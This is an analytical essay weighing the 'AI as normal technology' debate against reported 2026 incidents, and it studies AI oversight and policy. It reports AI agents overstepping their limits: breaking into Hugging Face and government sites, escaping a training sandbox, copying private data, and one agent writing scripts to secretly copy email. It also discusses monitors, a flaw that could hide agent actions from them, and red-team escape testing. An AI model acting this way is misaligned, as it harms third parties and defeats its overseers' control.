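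The agents made little effort to falsify their reasoning, which is why monitoring it looks so effective in hindsight. But one agent reasoned that its thoughts were not necessarily logged. If the agents were candid because they did not expect anyone to read their reasoning, developers should be cautious about relying on that candour in later models.

#### Was the harm reversible?

Hugging Face could undo most of the damage. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in. It found no sign that the agents had altered its public models, datasets or published software. The agents opened five customer datasets, which were apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym, according to Recorded Future.

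Confidentiality was harder to restore. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and deleting the copy does not ensure that nobody read it first. The same is true of the other private data the agents opened.

It is less clear why the damage was so limited. The agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters, and they left when their runs ended, having failed to find what they were looking for. So the damage was limited in large part because the agents' aim was narrow, and attackers with a different aim might have used the same access to destroy or alter data. In AISI's test, people did more to limit the harm. A maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI considers these examples of good practice, but warns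 that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

Hugging Face's recovery supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, with one complication. The company used AI to detect the intrusion and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried sending the events to leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. According to Hugging Face, its staff then used GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so attackers can download it just as easily.

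## Whether companies and governments apply the known safeguards

The fourth premise assumes that organisations apply the known remedies before they give an agent power. Hugging Face's recovery is evidence only about what an organisation can do after a breach. Evidence on the premise comes from a company that builds agents for routine office work, and from the laboratories and governments that had to respond to the incidents of 2026.

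### Developers who build agents for customers

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM about the agents they were building for jobs such as customer support and IT maintenance. Everyone they recruited had already tried to reduce some risk in an agent with real users. Before the interview, each developer described the product and rated which risks applied to it. During a call of about an hour, each developer ranked five of those risks and then drew a bow-tie diagram for one their team had worked on.

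A bow-tie diagram has the risk in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. The developers added the controls that prevent each cause or reduce each consequence. For the train ticket agent, the risk might be a payment with the wrong card. Keeping the agent out of the mailbox would be a control on the cause side, and giving the user an hour to cancel would be one on the consequence side.

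The controls fell into five groups:

- restricting the agent itself, for example by requiring approval, removing tools, setting easier goals or fixing some steps in advance;
- catching errors and recovering from them, with time limits, checks on results and retries;
- securing data and tools through access control and filtering;
- helping users to see what the agent did and to say clearly what they want;
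- ordinary good practice in software and language models, such as testing, monitoring and backups.

Most of this would be familiar to a safety engineer with no experience of language models, which supports the practitioners' case. The first group is a problem for that case, because developers often made agents safer by making them less autonomous. One team ended up with a predefined workflow instead of a fully adaptable system, and another developer said that an agent becomes less valuable the more its tools are limited.

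Least privilege therefore works roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but a company that applies it gives up part of what it is selling. Commercial pressure both encourages and discourages safety work. Fourteen of the 35 developers gave priority to risks that would spoil the agent's work, and thirteen to risks that would deter users. But 22 complained that controls add engineering costs, and nine had postponed safety work because of time pressure. Customers seem to make companies fix the failures that customers can see. Privacy and job losses, which worry the public a good deal, were not among the developers' main concerns.

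Responsibility was also unclear. Fifteen developers described risks in components that they considered outside their job or that other teams had built. One agent depended on a tool with a known vulnerability, and the team that owned the tool did not consider fixing it a priority. OpenAI's teams had a similar gap in responsibility before the July breach.

Thirteen developers told Lee and colleagues that mature controls for agents did not exist yet, and 17 worried that the available ones were inconsistent. Many controls use a language model to check the agent, and that model can also fail unpredictably. A developer can sometimes avoid this by writing the rule into ordinary code, but such code cannot judge whether an agent's explanation makes sense.

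All 35 developers had experience reducing risks and worked at one company, which had an AI ethics board. Other companies may well do less. The study came out in June, before the Hugging Face breach, so some of these teams may have changed their priorities since.

### Agents that are good at pursuing the wrong goal

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which sets out ten principles for managing agents, is the closest thing to an agreed list of remedies. Its controls cover agents that an attacker has compromised, that a user misuses or that malfunction, but not agents that competently pursue a wrong goal.

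This gap weakens testing and monitoring more than it weakens limits on access. Access limits restrict an agent whatever it is trying to do, so least privilege covers the missing category without being designed to. Testing and monitoring work better on the other categories, because a malfunctioning agent tends to leave visible errors and a hijacked one usually starts doing something unrelated to its task. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were working skilfully on something closely related to their task.

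The consensus also warns that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. This comes close to rejecting the fourth premise, even though the consensus broadly supports the third. But it also observes that doubts about agents' reliability have become a barrier to adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, which is some evidence for the fourth premise.

### OpenAI's August repairs and the September escape

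OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's models broke into Hugging Face and four other services in July.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network restrictions, reduced accounts' permanent access and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. These repairs all existed before July and are almost exactly what the security engineers had said was missing.

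OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Classifiers now inspect the model's internal activity at each token, the small unit of text a model produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff who receive an alert about a likely serious violation must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A total of one hour would have been fast enough in July, when the attack on Hugging Face took days, but too slow for anything that spread like Slammer. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdowns for severe cases to be fully automatic.

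The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A competitor that skipped it could run a fifth more agents for the same money, a modest but permanent advantage. OpenAI also reported that adopting the new standards was very costly and delayed its research.

On 20 September, a research model in a training run exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training for a second time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient.

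The September escape fits the first premise very well, because a configuration error is a very ordinary failure. It fits the fourth premise much less well, since OpenAI had just spent weeks hardening these environments while the industry watched, and had strong reasons to get it right.

OpenAI responded faster this time. It says the second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so the pause began on or very near the day of the escape. In the summer, the company had taken more than two months to notice the earlier incident. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to have to pause again as AI develops. Threshold proponents could take that as an admission that the repairs will keep falling behind, but a cautious operator of any hazardous plant would say the same.

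On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. This is the clearest case in the record of what the fourth premise predicts, because OpenAI had a more capable product, found it insufficiently reliable and did not sell it. But OpenAI continued the line of models, and AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

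Like OpenAI, Anthropic stopped some work after discovering breaches of its own. It said in August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

### Incidents that came to light late

Pausing helps only if someone notices the problem. Condon describes several incidents from the summer in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, although they collected only public information. In another, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

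In the case involving Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, the agents gained access in June, but OpenAI did not learn of it until August and reported it in September. The delay in discovering the access was a failure of monitoring, which more computing power might fix. The delay in reporting it came from a decision about when to tell people, so a classifier could not shorten it.

Google's case is worse in this respect. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability. It guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the others. Google disclosed the attacks on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

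| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini enters three companies | May | 18 September | Google disclosed it after a newspaper's inquiry |
| OpenAI agents' Medicare access | June | September | OpenAI reported it after learning of it in August |
| Hugging Face breach | July | 16 July | Hugging Face detected it, and OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July |
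| Escape from an OpenAI training run | 20 September | Within a week | OpenAI disclosed it |
| An agent writes scripts to copy email | Autumn | 18 November | OpenAI disclosed it a few weeks later |

Companies may be getting faster at discovering incidents, but the table would show shorter discovery times for recent incidents even if they weren't. An incident from September that takes six months to discover will not be known until March, so the recent rows can contain only incidents that somebody found quickly. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate incubation periods early in an outbreak, because people with long incubation periods have not fallen ill yet.

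Finding other incidents will probably take much more searching. Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Most of them have not appeared in any public account.

### Testing the repairs before restarting

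OpenAI restarted too hastily after its first repair in early July, but in September it had teams of its own agents try to break out of the rebuilt environments before it restarted.

According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source components and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's own services. They escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses before it resumed training on 1 October. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a new approach based on offline environments and several layers of isolation.

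One of the flaws was in Brotli, a program that compresses data for much of the web. Its developers had fixed the mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version, so the software people used remained vulnerable for months. Slammer similarly exploited a flaw for which a patch had existed for six months. An agent that reads source code could learn to look for flaws that have been fixed in the code but not in the software people use.

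OpenAI concluded that the tests had found no way to reach the internet that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitoring. Difficult routes could still exist, as could easy ones that the monitoring would detect. A company relying on defence in depth can accept both, as long as the monitoring works.

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the two organisations had not verified this.

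A safeguard can also create new problems. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent, after its context had been reset, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected but was not certain that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist planted instructions. If so, a remedy for one known problem caused another that nobody expected, which would be consistent with Perrow's theory of accidents.

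### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. All the earlier pauses had followed something going wrong, but Amodei said this one did not. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time.

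If the account is accurate, this is better evidence for the fourth premise than anything OpenAI did, because Anthropic took the time before a failure occurred. Six weeks is also a long time to give up, since Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other staff will follow. Anthropic also says it has fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. The number is impressive, but it also indicates how vulnerable those systems were when the company was already training some of the world's most capable models. Smaller research projects continued during the delay and will make up some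 of the lost time.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, questions how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the pause had happened, since only the company knew the original start date and only it will decide when the work is good enough. The post concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so there probably was a delay. It also notes that Anthropic's products kept shipping. That is a fair complaint about the publicity, but a delay to the next generation would not have affected this quarter's releases.

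Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's training delay. The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the market rewards safety, but an index provider was also adding the shares to its indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. One day's price can't show how much each effect contributed.

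#### Waiting before a model helps to build the next one

Anthropic also introduced a rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The rule is a rather weak version of the circuit breaker that sceptics could propose for automated research, and at least one company has adopted it voluntarily.

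A fixed waiting period has the useful effect of slowing progress most when the development cycle is fastest. Suppose each generation of models takes 120 days to produce the next, and none of the work can start until the newest model is available. A 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 134 days and slow progress by about 10 per cent. If automation cut the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would slow progress by about a third, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would slow it by two thirds or more. These numbers are invented, and they overstate the slowdown because research with the previous model would continue during the wait.

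It also exempts safety, security and alignment research, which can use the new model immediately, and Anthropic decides which projects count. Even for an honest company, the boundary is hard to draw, because a method that makes a model more reliable usually also makes it more useful.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says Dario Amodei's essay rests on a theory of alignment through operational excellence, in which careful people with good procedures can make the risks very small. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks even the standards Anthropic is aiming for are far too low for the systems that come next. This is a short version of the threshold view, and it is compatible with everything Anthropic did in November.

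### What governments have required

Narayanan and Kapoor responded to worries about arms races by arguing that regulators had ended them before by making owners bear the cost of accidents. So far, American regulators have mostly asked questions. An official confirmed to Reuters in September that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is conducting an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. An inquiry can obtain documents that journalists could not, but it does not require anyone to monitor a training run.

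The voluntary White House accord of 29 September calls for internal controls and outside auditors at the companies that signed it. President Trump had already told reporters, in remarks that Condon quotes, that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although he had also agreed with China's president to share information on AI dangers.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028, at least about a year and a half after the Hugging Face breach. That would be faster than most regulation. The share-trading limits that followed the Flash Crash took nearly three years. But after reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The first agents audited under the Illinois law will be several generations newer than those that prompted the concern.

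The European Union is further ahead. Since August, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind most agents. These powers are new, and their existence will matter less to this dispute than how the Commission uses them when a model escapes during training, before anyone has placed it on the European market.

Amodei's proposals for American law would cover that earlier stage. UA.News reports that he wants companies to assess risks before they train a model, use it internally or sell it, and to report serious incidents publicly. Licensed outside organisations or government agencies would test the models, and evaluators with the same access as employees would work inside the companies. Google's four months of silence would have broken the law under such a reporting requirement. The evaluators could answer Tech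 Trenches' question about the start date. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people, which is a much vaguer idea to enforce.

Companies that write their own regulation deserve some suspicion, particularly when the rules would also bind smaller rivals. But in this case the companies mostly propose measures that outside critics had already demanded.

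#### Liability

Narayanan and Kapoor want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. A company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to find out which safeguards are missing, so a court does not have to.

Liability gives companies less reason to apply safeguards when outsiders cannot trace every breach to the company responsible. Suppose monitoring a set of evaluations costs £1 million and would prevent a breach that has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would cause £20 million of damage. Society gains from the monitoring because the expected damage is £2 million. But if outsiders trace only one breach in four, the company expects to pay just £500,000 without monitoring, so skipping it is cheaper. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it because OpenAI came forward. Liability therefore needs incident reporting, a way to trace agents, or damages large enough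 to make up for untraced breaches.

It also cannot recover more than a company is worth. That amount would cover the damage from a breach like July's, but not from the catastrophes that threshold proponents worry about.

### Is correction working?

The two readings of this record rest on the same events but differ on what counts as a repeat. If the failure in July was a flaw in a package server, OpenAI fixed it, and September's configuration error was a new problem. If the failure was that an agent in training reached the internet when it was not supposed to, the August repairs did not work.

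The second description fits Leveson's approach to safety better, because the system again did something it must never do. Fixing one route at a time suits faults that don't lead a system to search for another, though Knight Capital's experience in 2012 showed that it doesn't always work even for those. By October OpenAI seems to have concluded that fixing single routes wasn't enough, since it moved training offline and tested the whole boundary.

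The drop in severity between the two incidents supports the optimistic reading. In July, agents controlled clusters at another company for days. In September, a model gained limited internet access and OpenAI contained it. The same kind of failure recurred, but it was smaller and ended sooner, which is the usual pattern of correction in industries that have become safe. Two events are far too few to establish a trend, but proponents of the threshold view who treat the recurrence as decisive have to explain why the second failure was so much milder.

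The record does not support the fourth premise as Narayanan and Kapoor first stated it. OpenAI gave its agents dangerous abilities and a route to the internet, with reduced safeguards, before it knew how they would behave, and added the remedies afterwards. The weaker premise, that organisations correct themselves after a bad failure, has held up reasonably well for the leading laboratories, but they have acted under intense publicity and mostly by choice. There is little comparable evidence about companies that attract less attention, and the IBM interviews suggest that many of their developers lack the tools, time or authority to make similar corrections.

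Whether the repairs are catching up with the flaws is something outsiders could estimate. Biologists count fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch, and software engineers use the same method for bugs. If one team finds n₁ flaws, a second team working independently finds n₂, and m flaws appear on both lists, the total number of flaws is roughly

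N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose OpenAI's agents found 20 weaknesses and an outside team found 15. If ten were the same, the estimated total would be 30. The teams would have found 25 of those, leaving about five. If only two were the same, the estimated total would be 150, leaving well over 100. Two teams that used similar models would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low, so the second team should work as differently as possible from the first. OpenAI has now had both kinds of test, its own and the review by METR and Redwood Research. If the companies published how far such lists overlap for each new model, people could judge whether the safeguards are keeping pace much better than they can by counting pauses.

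## What each side said would change its mind

Narayanan and Kapoor never expected evidence alone to end the argument. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that differences in worldview would probably remain even if the tone of the debate improved. They still tried to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. The AI Futures Project has made its own predictions, and the two camps have made some together. A few of these predictions are good tests, but others would be consistent with almost any outcome.

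A result can favour one view over another only if the two views gave it different odds. Bayes' rule expresses this as

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if A is right ÷ chance of the result if B is right)

A reader who starts undecided puts the odds between view A and view B at 1 to 1. If an event had an 80 per cent chance under A and a 20 per cent chance under B, its occurrence should move the reader to 4 to 1 in favour of A. If it had an 80 per cent chance under both, the reader should stay at 1 to 1, even though each side can claim a successful prediction.

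### The predictions of April 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. They think the error of such people, especially in teams with simple tools, is already close to the minimum that chance allows. In their later guide, they explained that this minimum is not fixed, since better polling would lower it and people can use AI to improve their own forecasts.

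Forecasters often grade predictions with the Brier score, (p − o)². Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance on all the available information. A forecaster who says 70 per cent will score, on average,

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

Nobody can beat that average without more information. A forecaster who says 60 per cent will average 0.22. Luck affects each outcome so much that it would take more than 300 independent questions of this kind to be reasonably sure which forecaster was better.

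A tournament can ask that many questions, so the prediction is testable in principle. But Narayanan and Kapoor did not say how large a gap would be meaningful, and they admitted that it was unclear how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration. If an AI system won by 0.01, both sides could argue that the result supported their view.

Their other prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests. Experiments with charity donations cannot refute it, so researchers would need to pay people to resist persuasion. For example, they could promise employees £50 for keeping a dummy password secret, then compare how many reveal it to a trained human caller and how many reveal it to an AI.

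#### Adoption and control work

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and they called the adoption rate of new applications a key metric. The two sides interpret this metric differently. The AI Futures Project cites high rates of use among doctors and lawyers, while Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such surveys mix risky uses with harmless ones. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, less than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day.

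These figures are too old to describe the agents of 2026. The AI Futures Project also rejects time spent as a measure of importance. It notes that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a single chatbot session could give an official tariff rates for the whole world. This is a good objection for agents, since one agent with access to a company's payments can do more damage than a thousand people asking for advice. The AI Futures Project predicts that its adoption figures are the lowest they will ever be, but this is not much of a test, because Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to rise.

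Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted in the 2025 essay that a growing share of human work would consist of controlling AI, much as factory work came to include supervising machines. They expected market forces to drive most of this change. They counted monitoring and perhaps even specifying tasks as control, so the prediction would be hard to prove wrong. In their September 2026 essay on AI as Normal Technology, they say that control *should* become both a job in itself and a part of every job, and they call for policy and organisational changes to make that happen. They seem less confident that the market will do it unaided.

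#### A condition for restricting AI

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also opposed restricting AI that finds software flaws, because they thought it helped defenders more than attackers. They wrote that restrictions would be counterproductive unless that balance changed. In September 2026, they considered it plausible that more capable agents would change that balance. They were not certain, but they thought the evidence justified urgent action.

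They propose helping defenders, which fits their preference for resilience. But by their own 2025 reasoning, a lasting advantage for attackers would remove one of their main arguments against restricting the most capable cyber models. They could still object that restrictions concentrate power or are impossible to enforce.

### What the two camps agree on

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. That July, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, then brought them together to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November.

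Their agreement depends on the term "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They define it as something like "humans in the cloud": AI systems that can learn, adapt, handle new situations, act autonomously and coordinate with one another at least as well as the best people. Such systems could do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

Both camps broadly accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that it would not be normal if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. In that case, they write, the normal technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". This is the clearest condition Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted that would defeat their view. They make an exception if AI reaches the same level more slowly, through long experience in the real world, because they think their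 framework might remain helpful along the way.

The condition is a poor guide to agent risk in the meantime. An agent could defeat every software safeguard around it and still not count as strong AGI because it couldn't run a hospital. The AI 2027 team partly allows for this in a footnote, where it says that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI.

#### The shared dates

The two camps share several expectations with dates:

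- by 2027 or 2028, AI could match or beat experts on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5;
- strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029;
- in early 2029 the world will look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently;
- at the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website.

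Progress on benchmarks has been fast. They thought that by 2028 AI might solve even ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was about 0.5 per cent when it came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in another that used features designed by OpenAI.

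This does little to settle the dispute, because the two camps had jointly predicted it, though only as a possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor also think benchmark scores reveal little about how well AI can do real work. Passing a law exam, for example, doesn't show that a model can practise law. The AI 2027 team agrees that there is a gap between benchmarks and real work but thinks it is smaller. It considers results on RE-Bench, which tests research engineering, and HCAST, which tests longer software tasks, important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

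The Asterisk article predicts that before strong AGI, AI will mostly work as a tool and will not operate autonomously for long periods. Both camps share this expectation, but it already looks doubtful. The agents in the Hugging Face breach kept an attack going for days, and a later version of GPT-6 Astra typically worked for about 15 hours to get through AISI's simulated network. The article doesn't define "long", but both camps seem to have underestimated how soon agents would act for extended periods. The expectation about science is least secure in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof.

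#### Booking a flight

Both sides imagine an agent that is asked to book a flight to Paris, gets distracted by the website, books nothing and then lies about having finished. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but would not book a flight to London by accident. The example would be a better test if the two sides gave it different probabilities.

They say only that none of them would be very surprised by such failures at the end of 2029, so neither outcome would contradict the statement. But they disagree in a footnote about how long the flaws will last. The AI 2027 team expects developers to fix them plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. If agents could book flights as dependably as travel agents by the early 2030s, this would count against the normal technology view. To show that an agent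 fails less than once in 1,000 bookings, a tester would need about 3,000 bookings in a row without a failure, which is affordable if the tester can cancel them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. That prediction could fail at any time, but nobody can confirm it before 2075.

#### Where they disagree about control

The camps agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They say current systems should not have autonomous control over data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. This is a strong version of least privilege, so the camps would give a company much the same advice as each other about agents today.

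They disagree about how long that advice will be enough, because the AI 2027 team still expects control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The article names no experiment that would settle the disagreement. Tests on AISI's simulated network would come closer to settling it if a competent security team were defending the network.

The participants said they were still working together on metrics that could distinguish between their two futures. A reader commenting on the article asked what observable evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind.

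### The revision of September 2026

In AI as Normal Technology on 14 September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor partly explained what would change their minds. They conceded that they had neglected the risks of developing and evaluating AI, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had underplayed jaggedness, AI's tendency to be excellent at one task and poor at another, and so had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

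The last concession is hard to reconcile with a rule they set a year earlier. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, nor a disappointing model make anyone more sympathetic to it. The rule was fair to both sides and followed from their belief that the effects of AI depend on many steps after invention. But they now say that cyberattacks have unusual properties that let agents carry them out autonomously. If an agent can use a new skill to do damage without waiting for customers or institutions, a breakthrough is relevant evidence.

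Their position is still consistent. In their own summary of the May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Rapid progress in one field need not mean that AI has crossed a general threshold, and they recommend a separate defence for each risk. But most safeguards around agents are software, so AI that is skilled at cybersecurity also threatens the defences against other risks.

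#### Has the continuity hypothesis survived?

Narayanan and Kapoor say the recent incidents support the continuity hypothesis, because the public learned about "rogue" agents while the agents were still weak and clumsy. They add that even these relatively small harms caused a fierce reaction, and they credit the safety community with keeping companies under pressure.

A run of mild incidents would support the hypothesis only weakly. Suppose the hypothesis is false and severity is random, with one loss-of-control incident in a hundred being catastrophic. The first ten would still all be mild with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. Even if the hypothesis made ten mild incidents certain, seeing them would raise an undecided reader's confidence in it only from 50 to about 52.5 per cent. Most threshold proponents don't think severity is random, but they also expect early failures to be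 mild, because early agents are weak.

It is also unclear which event counts as the danger and which as the warning. If the Hugging Face breach was the danger, the warning came in May, when agents first left messages for one another, and OpenAI failed to use it. If the danger is a future catastrophe, the breach was the warning and the hypothesis has held so far. Under the second reading, every lesser incident supports the hypothesis and only a catastrophe could disprove it, by which time it would be too late to learn from the failure.

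Researchers could fix this by naming a dangerous behaviour in advance. Let W be the time between the first public evidence of a weak version and the first seriously harmful case, and let R be the time people need to prepare. The hypothesis is reassuring only if

W > R

W already looks fairly long for self-replication. AISI recorded two years of rising scores on the component skills, yet Anthropic reported in October 2026 that no fully autonomous replicator existed. W looks much shorter for breaking into a well-defended network, since GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's hardest simulation but GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed.

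A similar test is more urgent for concealment, because hidden behaviour produces no public evidence. Testers could tell each new model to carry out a forbidden action secretly, then record how often the monitors caught it. A slow decline in the detection rate across models would support the hypothesis, while a sudden collapse would be strong evidence against it.

#### The response of companies

Narayanan and Kapoor say it remains an open question whether the public reaction will meaningfully change companies' behaviour. They call this a test of their framework's usefulness. This is narrower than a test of its truth, since known safeguards could work and companies could still fail to use them. In describing the test, they set no deadline and don't define a meaningful change.

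Six days after the essay came out, another OpenAI agent escaped, though it did much less than the agents in July. OpenAI's repairs and Anthropic's decision to delay training without an incident to prompt it count in favour of the framework. So far the framework has done reasonably well at the two companies under the most scrutiny, where it was most likely to succeed.

### Can AI do AI research?

The main disagreement is about recursive self-improvement. In its 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project expected it to begin between 2027 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor have said their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens, so both sides accept that progress in automating research matters.

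Most tests of this use tasks whose answers a computer can check. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues wanted to test open-ended research, in which a scientist has to choose a promising idea and recognise when it is failing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), they introduced "shadow evaluations". They took two unpublished AI papers, asked the original authors to write down the main research questions, and gave those questions to agents. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing and model access. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

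The researchers spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. According to their August 2026 account on AI as Normal Technology, the agents suggested some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. Within a day the agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims, and they never fundamentally changed course. They consulted AI reviewers, which found many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They finished with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent.

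Two rejections are weak evidence about how often agents fail, because an agent that succeeds 78 per cent of the time would still fail twice in a row about one time in twenty. The logs are better evidence because they show how the agents failed, and the failures look like poor judgement rather than bad luck. However, the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A reader also pointed out that the study tested both the model and the software around it, a research set-up built on OpenClaw.

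Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their known position could have influenced the study. They recruited collaborators with other views, who disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had just got stuck on their first ideas. They plan to repeat the study with more papers and newer models, and would like people who oppose their view to join the core team. The study came out before GPT-6 Astra, so repeating it would be more useful than arguing further over the first result.

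#### Why the answer could change late

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if accurate, the figure does not mean that research has become 26 per cent faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor use Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to explain why. If AI can speed up a share f of the research process by a factor of s, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

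1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

When AI does its share a hundred times as fast as people, the results are:

| Share of the process that AI speeds up | Speed of the whole process |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times as fast |
| 50% | 2 times as fast |
| 70% | 3.3 times as fast |
| 95% | 17 times as fast |
| 99% | 50 times as fast |

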